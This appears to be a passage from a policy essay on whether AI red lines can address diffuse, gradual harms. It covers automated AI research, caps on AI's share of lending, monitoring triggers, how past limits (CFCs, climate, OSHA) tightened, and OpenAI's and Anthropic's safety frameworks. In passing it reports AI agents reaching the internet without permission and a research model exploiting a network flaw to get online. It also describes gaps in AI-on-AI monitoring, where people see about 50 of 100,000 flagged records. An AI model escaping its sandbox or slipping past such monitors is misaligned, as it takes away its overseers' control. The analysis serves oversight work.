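Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her account. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed, though the same connections also help countries send each other aid. The second is that the accumulation of small harms is too complex to predict. She considers this complexity an advantage because it encourages closer monitoring. She leaves open the thresholds at which accumulated harm becomes dangerous, and until someone can identify them, legislators have little to write into a prohibition.

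In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks Kasirzadeh treats society as too passive, as do Kulveit and colleagues. In his view, they describe the feedback that would make matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

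Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account this only leads governments to watch them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict and suppress protests. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. If he is right about resistance, diffuse harm is less likely to end in catastrophe, but it is no easier to prohibit.

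People also have to notice a harm and mind it before they resist. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. But at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have 10,000 such conversations each day.

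Some users repeatedly asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and apparently sent what it wrote. Few people would want to ban an AI system from suggesting a text message. But Sharma and colleagues think that repeated instances compound, because someone who keeps acting on other people's values may end up in a life that doesn't suit them. Users nevertheless rated the worrying conversations more favorably than usual, so a regulator that relied on complaints might be slow to notice the problem.

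The study has important limits. It mostly rated the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. To protect privacy, they examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow users over time. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### A quarter of Anthropic's research

AI companies are automating their own research in a similarly gradual way. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic based the figure on internal messages and documents, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Led" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while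 a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning Claude did at least large parts of the task, but none was at AL5.

The self-improvement example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* applies only "without explicit human authorization". A person supervises all work at AL4, so none of that 26% seems likely to break the rule, and 90% probably wouldn't either. If the increase was spread evenly over six months, it was about four percentage points a month, with no obvious point at which to stop.

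In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the argument in the risk report Anthropic published in February left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. For example, if tasks are done one after another, and AI does half the work instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed, the research goes twice as fast.

| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Speed of research compared with no AI |
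|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Real AI systems take time and need supervision, so the table overstates their direct effect, though these systems may also help people do the remaining work faster. The speed of research rises smoothly at first and then very steeply, with no natural place to draw a line. A ban on full automation alone would allow research to go 100 times faster than before.

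One researcher told Field and colleagues, in an interview about red lines, that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Suppose a law barred companies from letting AI lead more than half of their research. That limit is concrete, but a company could comply by dividing each project into smaller tasks and having an employee direct each task more closely. If the employee just passed on Claude's plan, the work would count as AL3 and go almost as fast as before.

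Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected AI to progress from speeding up researchers' work to handling parts of it, and then to running whole projects. One criticized the "all or nothing view" that self-improvement will suddenly start working one day, and said it seemed much more gradual. A red line at the last stage could still keep a person in a position to stop the process, but it would do little about the speed the process had already reached.

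### Children who talk to chatbots every day

For AI systems meant for children, the Global Call's organisers want assessments and monitoring as well as a ban, because they consider the harms cumulative.

Suppose a 12-year-old talks to a friendly chatbot for 90 minutes a day, or nearly 550 hours a year. Every message might be kind and honest. If she sees less of her friends, or gets little practice at handling disagreements, nobody could point to the message that caused it. Sharma and colleagues did not study children, so their figures can't show how often this happens. Researchers would have to follow many children to find out.

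Before release, assessors could check the chatbot's design, for example whether it urges a child to stay when she says goodbye. To observe a year of use, the company would have to monitor the chatbot after release and keep records of a child's behaviour for months, which creates its own privacy risk.

If each company monitored only its own app, they would also miss a child who spends 30 minutes on each of three apps. Each company would see a moderate user, just as each lending company in the earlier example had only 4% of the decisions.

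### Limits on the total

A government could instead limit the total, as the United States did in 1990 to reduce acid rain. Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power plants at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level, with the full cap taking effect in 2010. Regulators divided the cap into one-ton allowances that companies could trade. A new power plant generally had to buy allowances from existing owners, so it didn't raise the total.

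The same method would work on the loan example in principle. If the government capped AI's share of loan decisions at 30% and issued allowances, the fifteen products could each make 2% of the decisions. A sixteenth company could enter only by buying allowances from the others. If the cap had no exceptions, it would itself be a red line, but for the whole sector.

Regulators can weigh sulphur dioxide, and a ton from one power plant is roughly comparable with a ton from another. Loan decisions are harder to count. A loan officer who accepts 99% of an AI system's recommendations is nominally making the decisions, and a bank could use such officers to stay under the cap. Regulators would also have to set the cap without knowing what total is safe, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question. But this uncertainty needn't rule out a cap, since Congress chose a round figure for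 sulphur dioxide, a cut of 10 million tons from 1980 levels.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more profit a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and countries that give up AI's benefits may lose power to those that don't. These pressures are a serious problem for limits on AI research, where companies and governments compete across borders. A national cap on automated lending would be easier to enforce, because banks usually need a licence in the countries where they lend.

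A cap may suit surveillance even better. A city could limit the total number of streets under live facial recognition, no matter how many police forces and agencies wanted to use it. Without a cap, each agency might install a small, lawful system until together these systems covered the whole city.

### Monitoring with triggers

Kasirzadeh would keep centralised control for sudden catastrophes and add a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised.

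Measurements are more useful if governments decide beforehand how they will respond to them. In the loan example, banks could report AI's share every three months. At 20%, a regulator might test whether the products all make the same mistakes. At 40%, banks might have to keep enough trained staff to hear appeals, and at 60%, new products might need approval. These figures are invented, but real thresholds don't have to be exact. Setting the first one too low would cause some unnecessary testing, whereas a ban set too low could remove a useful product.

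*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control in military systems may go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. It suggests looking for trends. For instance, an army might track the share of an AI system's recommendations that officers reject. If that share fell from 20% to 2% in three years, the recommendations might have improved, or the officers might have stopped checking them. Feeding the system false data in drills would help show which had happened.

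In AI research, governments would depend on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic chose the measure it applied to itself. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

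Anthropic also needs AI to monitor AI. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. According to Mint, one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. The company says its monitoring should also catch problems that develop gradually across several agents. If the automated review missed such a problem, people would be unlikely to find it in the 50 or so records they see.

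Noticing a trend also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. OpenAI's staff knew in May that AI agents were getting onto the internet without permission, but the company was still running risky tests in July.

### Harms the lines were never meant to cover

Proponents of red lines can reply that a ban on AI control of nuclear launches isn't at fault if banks automate their lending, just as nobody blames a ban on drink-driving for failing to reduce exhaust fumes. This is a good answer to a critic who only lists what red lines leave out. Diffuse harm would exist without any red lines, and neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues blame red lines for it.

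The reply is weaker if campaigners suggest their prohibitions cover more than they do. The signed text of the Global Call lists mass unemployment among AI's dangers just before it asks for red lines, but none of the organisers' ten examples of red lines would protect anyone's job. The text calls an agreement "necessary" and doesn't claim it would be enough, but a minister who read it quickly could still think signing a treaty would deal with unemployment too.

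The reply fails if a red line draws attention away from diffuse harm. Whether it does depends on who works on the red line. Diplomats who negotiate a ban on AI nuclear launches would probably never have inspected lending software, so loan applicants lose nothing. But if an AI regulator has 20 staff and assigns 18 of them to checking that models don't cross red lines, only two remain for everything else, including children's chatbots. Those two may struggle to get more help, because slow harm seldom produces an incident that makes the news.

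*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a common view that officials focus on conspicuous minor problems and neglect serious ones that few people notice. It argues that the trouble goes deeper because institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay and remove it. The theory concerns a future with much more powerful AI and offers no evidence about red lines. Most proposed red lines also concern dangers that are both conspicuous and serious, so time spent on them isn't obviously wasted.

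However, public fear of runaway self-improvement seems to have increased interest in the slower automation already under way. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic said it published the figures because "the public needs more information" as the world considers slowing AI development.

But a red line at AL5 would have required Anthropic to report only whether any of its research was fully autonomous. The answer would presumably have been no in both February and August, so readers would not have learned about the rise to 26%.

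## Whether agreed limits tighten or loosen over time

A red line at AL5 would be more useful if governments could move it to AL4 once they had learned more. Proponents present their short lists as a start, and a low minimum matters less if it later rises. Some agreed limits have become much stricter within a few years, while others have barely changed in half a century. OpenAI and Anthropic have both already relaxed parts of their safety frameworks.

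### How a 50% cut in CFCs became a ban

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation, was thinning badly over Antarctica every spring. The main suspects were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Two years later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by 1999. Developing countries got ten more years.

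The 50% cut in CFCs that governments first agreed to would not have saved the ozone layer. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so chlorine would have kept building up. In 1988 a chemical company could have defended its output as within internationally agreed limits, much as critics expect AI companies to do. But governments tightened the limits twice in the next four years.

| Meeting | What industrial countries agreed to do about CFCs |
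|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve them by 1999 |
| London, 1990 | End them by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End them by 1996, apart from a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers |

The negotiators had written the protocol so that it could change. Members had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, so nobody had to argue for reopening the treaty. A year before each review, they had to convene panels of scientific, technical and economic experts. Members could also deepen the cuts for chemicals already listed by a two-thirds vote, and the new cuts would bind every member about six months later without ratification. In practice they decided by consensus, but a country that wanted to block a change knew that it could be outvoted. Adding a new chemical was harder because it required an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

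Scientific evidence and commercial interest both helped tighten the limits on CFCs. In early March 1988 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, refused a request from three American senators to stop making them. Later that month a large panel of scientists concluded that CFCs were destroying ozone, and within days DuPont said it would phase them out. It was already working on replacements, which a stricter treaty would help it sell. In London, rich countries set up a fund to pay for the changes in poorer ones. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

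The ban did push companies into another harmful activity that was still legal. Many of them replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but can warm the planet over a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. It took members until 2016, nearly thirty years after the original treaty, to agree to cut HFCs by more than 80%.

Members could also check whether the rules were working by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Air measurements can't show whether a company is training a forbidden AI system.

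### A lower temperature limit and higher emissions

Governments formally adopted a limit of 2°C of global warming in 2010. Small island states considered this too high and secured a review that would look at 1.5°C. From 2013 to 2015, more than 70 experts took part in a UN dialogue for the review. Its final report described the 2°C limit as "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended", rejected the idea that warming up to that level was safe, and said that less warming would be better.

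Schlesinger had made the same complaint about planetary boundaries, but this time it was accepted in the official process. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments promised to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The review had led to a stricter text within five years.

Actual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose instead, from about 35 billion tonnes in 2015 to about 38 billion in 2025. The calendar year 2024 was the first to be more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, although a single year doesn't break a limit on long-term warming.

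Climate policy is a good place to look for the ceiling effect, because scientists translate temperature limits into "carbon budgets", a term that suggests the whole amount is available to use. In 2021 the UN's climate panel estimated that, from the start of 2020, people could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. For 2°C the figure was 1,350 billion. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, the first budget would last roughly 12 years and the second 34. A government that wanted to delay cuts could use the larger budget as an excuse.

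But it is hard to argue that the limits made emissions rise. Emissions were rising long before anyone adopted a limit, and their growth slowed from about 20% in the decade before the Paris Agreement to about 7% in the decade after. Cheaper solar and wind power probably explains much of the slowdown. Most governments' policies would have taken the world past 2°C, so governments weren't treating it as a level they were free to approach. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming, down from well over 3°C when governments met in Paris.

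The text of the Paris Agreement was fairly easy to tighten because no country had to accept a particular share of the cuts. Each country sets its own target and is supposed to make it more ambitious every five years. Negotiators could tighten the text of an AI agreement in the same way, with more red lines and stronger wording, without any developer having to do anything differently.

### Exposure limits from 1971

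When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing safety standards without the usual procedures. In 1971 OSHA adopted several hundred limits on chemicals in workplace air, most of them from a list that an association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968.

The association still revises its list every year, while most of OSHA's limits have stayed the same. OSHA allows an average of 200 parts per million of toluene, a paint solvent, over a working day, which is ten times what the association now recommends. OSHA says on its website that many of its limits are "outdated and inadequate for ensuring protection of worker health".

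In 1989 OSHA tried to update its chemical exposure limits with a single rule that lowered 212 limits and created 164 new ones. Companies and unions challenged the rule, and in 1992 a federal appeals court struck all of it down. The judges held that the agency had to show, for each chemical, that the old limit left workers at significant risk and that employers could feasibly meet the new one. Congress's auditors later found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a safety standard. At that pace, redoing the 1989 rule ten chemicals at a time would take over 260 years.

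The courts made it hard to revise limits that Congress had made easy to adopt. A legislature could repeat this with AI by copying today's company thresholds into law and then requiring years of evidence to change each one.

A frozen limit is worst for people whose employers do only what the law requires. Many large companies voluntarily follow stricter limits. American employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. In 1987 another appeals court held that an employer can violate this duty while complying with a specific standard, if it knows that the standard doesn't protect its workers. But OSHA has to prove such cases one at a time. This shows how a claim of compliance can lose its meaning as knowledge improves, but it doesn't show that employers who do only the minimum would have been more careful without the 1971 limits.

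### What OpenAI halted for Astra

AI companies can change their own limits whenever they like. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Fortune (2025) reports that the company originally said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk". In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, and even critical-risk ones if a rival had already released something similar.

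These changes were smaller than they sound. The first version scored risk after accounting for safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could already be rated medium. The new clause about rivals does let OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a rival with lower standards, but only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and remains more protective than the rival.

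OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, which it reserved for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harms also had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. A companion chatbot that slowly empties its customers' savings would therefore fall outside the framework, however persuasive it was. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and misuse monitoring.

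As far as the public record shows, OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards was still in force when it rated Astra Critical for cyber skills on 1 September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and its Astra announcement links to a page about the April 2025 update.

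OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It paused some activities and continued others.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused or restarted |
|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them case by case |
| Weeks after the attack | Paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
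| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, but continued smaller runs and some work on Astra |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and called its safeguards sufficient for release, with some small experimental runs still on hold |

Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the rule began to apply. On 7 August OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out Critical skills. If that triggered the rule, a partial pause wasn't enough unless OpenAI had already specified the necessary safeguards. If the rule applied only from the formal rating, OpenAI could say that it had specified them by then and didn't need to halt. The framework leaves the decision to OpenAI's own leaders, with oversight from a committee of its board.

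The wording was also weak, because a company can specify a safeguard on paper before anyone has built or tested it. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 version for leaving it very unclear how much assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI said in the same framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It seems to have missed that target. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

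In practice, though, OpenAI became stricter than it had been before July. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 20 September a research model exploited a flaw in the network settings and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and has since built a system that can cut off a research run's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a new requirement for safety cases during training and the decision to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

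An incident prompted the 11-day stop, not a capability threshold. OpenAI showed more restraint than its written limits required, but mostly after something had gone wrong, and it could reverse the extra restraint without breaking any promise.

### Anthropic drops a pledge to pause and then pauses

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, which in practice meant pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. It removed the pledge on 24 February 2026.

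Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies hadn't shown that it was high. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic also thought a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible, and cited a RAND report's view that nobody could yet provide security against the most capable state hackers. Firstpost quotes a company statement that also blamed "heightened competition".

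Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge had always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 the pledge was weaker than many people had assumed. Williams and Freund also describe how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force an expensive pause.

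Anthropic raised one threshold just as its models were approaching it. Under the old policy, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks if a model could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, AI that could compress two years of progress into one. This is close to what critics of self-imposed limits would predict. However, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and it now has to publish wider risk reports every three to six months.

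Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any competitor's better ones if the cost was comparable. Williams and Freund were unhappy at first that the pledge was gone, but decided that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The blogger thezvi was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

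The new policy also set nonbinding public goals. One was to build an internal system that could find ways round Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic, which chose the goal and judged the result itself, reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met the goal in October, almost three months early.

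In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By the end of November it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

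Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company takes 120 days to build each model with help from the last, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12%, a 60-day wait by 50% and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because the older model could keep helping during the wait. Amodei said the wait might increase over time but set no date.

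Anthropic's pauses suggest that a company may do more than its written limits require. They also make it hard to say that removing the pledge made the company less careful overall. But the reasons for dropping the pledge, competition and slow governments, remain, and outsiders have no rule to cite if the company changes its mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Only a law or a treaty could require them to. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents his principles for such a law as a minimum and opposes broad pre-emption.

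### Why some limits could move

The limits that changed had different reviewers, different procedures and very different costs.

| Limit | Planned review | Who can tighten it | Affordable way to comply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | At least every four years | Two-thirds of members | Yes, within a few years | A 50% cut became a ban |
| Global warming | Yes | All governments, by consensus | Increasingly, especially for electricity | Stricter wording, higher emissions |
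| US workplace chemicals | None on a fixed schedule | OSHA, with proof for each chemical | Depends on the chemical | Most limits unchanged since 1971 |
| OpenAI's framework | No fixed date | OpenAI | At a significant cost | Looser wording in 2025, stricter practice in 2026 |
| Anthropic's policy | Regular updates | Anthropic | For some safeguards | Pause pledge removed, then voluntary pauses |

A regular review doesn't guarantee a stricter limit. Anthropic's updates weakened some commitments, and the climate review changed the text more than anyone's conduct. Who conducts the review also matters. Khlaaf and Myers West recall that Chauncey Starr, the nuclear risk analyst, thought a technologist's role in a democracy ended with measuring the risks. The Montreal panels worked roughly this way, with experts advising and governments deciding. By contrast, AI companies measure the risk, set the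 limit and decide whether they have crossed it.

The cost of complying may matter even more. Once DuPont expected to sell replacements for CFCs, a stricter treaty was good for its business. An AI developer that stops using its best model to build the next one has nothing equally profitable to do instead. It would benefit from a stricter rule only if the rule also held back its competitors.

The Montreal Protocol met nearly all of these conditions at once, so we can't tell from it which of them was essential. It is also famous because it worked. The campaign for AI red lines reasonably cites it, alongside treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and the high seas, to show that cooperation is possible, but a list of successes can't show how often agreements succeed. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224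 studies and found that treaties outside trade and finance had mostly not worked, and that enforcement was the only design feature studied that seemed likely to help. The review measured whether treaties achieved their aims, not whether limits tightened, but its results are a reason not to treat Montreal as typical. OSHA's list is a useful check because it contains hundreds of ordinary limits that nobody picked for their success, and most of them have stayed the same.

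### Room to tighten an AI treaty

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes a treaty with an independent oversight body, and suggests that the UN's scientific panel could identify which red lines are clear and verifiable. This would provide some of what helped the Montreal Protocol, which had outside evidence and a decision-maker other than the companies. The proposal doesn't mention a schedule for reviews, a voting rule for changes or money for countries that would struggle to comply. In the EU, the Commission must already consider every year whether the AI Act's list of banned practices needs changing, and legislators extended the list in 2026.

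An absolute prohibition can't tighten the way the CFC limits did, because it has no percentage to lower. Governments would have to add red lines or widen the definitions of existing ones. Under the Montreal rules, that would resemble adding a new chemical, which is the slower procedure. Drafters could avoid a similar delay by putting detailed definitions in an annex that members can change more easily. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did something similar in 2019, when they added the Novichok family of nerve agents to the convention's lists after an attack in Salisbury, England.

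On the other hand, a government would find it hard to loosen an absolute red line quietly. A company can decide that slightly weaker safeguards are still sufficient, and few outsiders will notice, but a state that gave an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons would plainly have broken its promise. Armed forces also have an obvious alternative, since officers already make these decisions. Red lines on self-improvement would come under much more pressure, because the forbidden activity could be extremely valuable and a company could argue about how much human authorisation is enough.

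A treaty could make tightening easier than loosening by letting two-thirds of members add a prohibition but requiring all of them to agree to remove one. But countries might refuse to join on those terms. In 1987 governments accepted that others could outvote them on chemicals they had already agreed to limit. In 2026 the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI, and would be unlikely to let other countries impose new prohibitions on its companies by vote.
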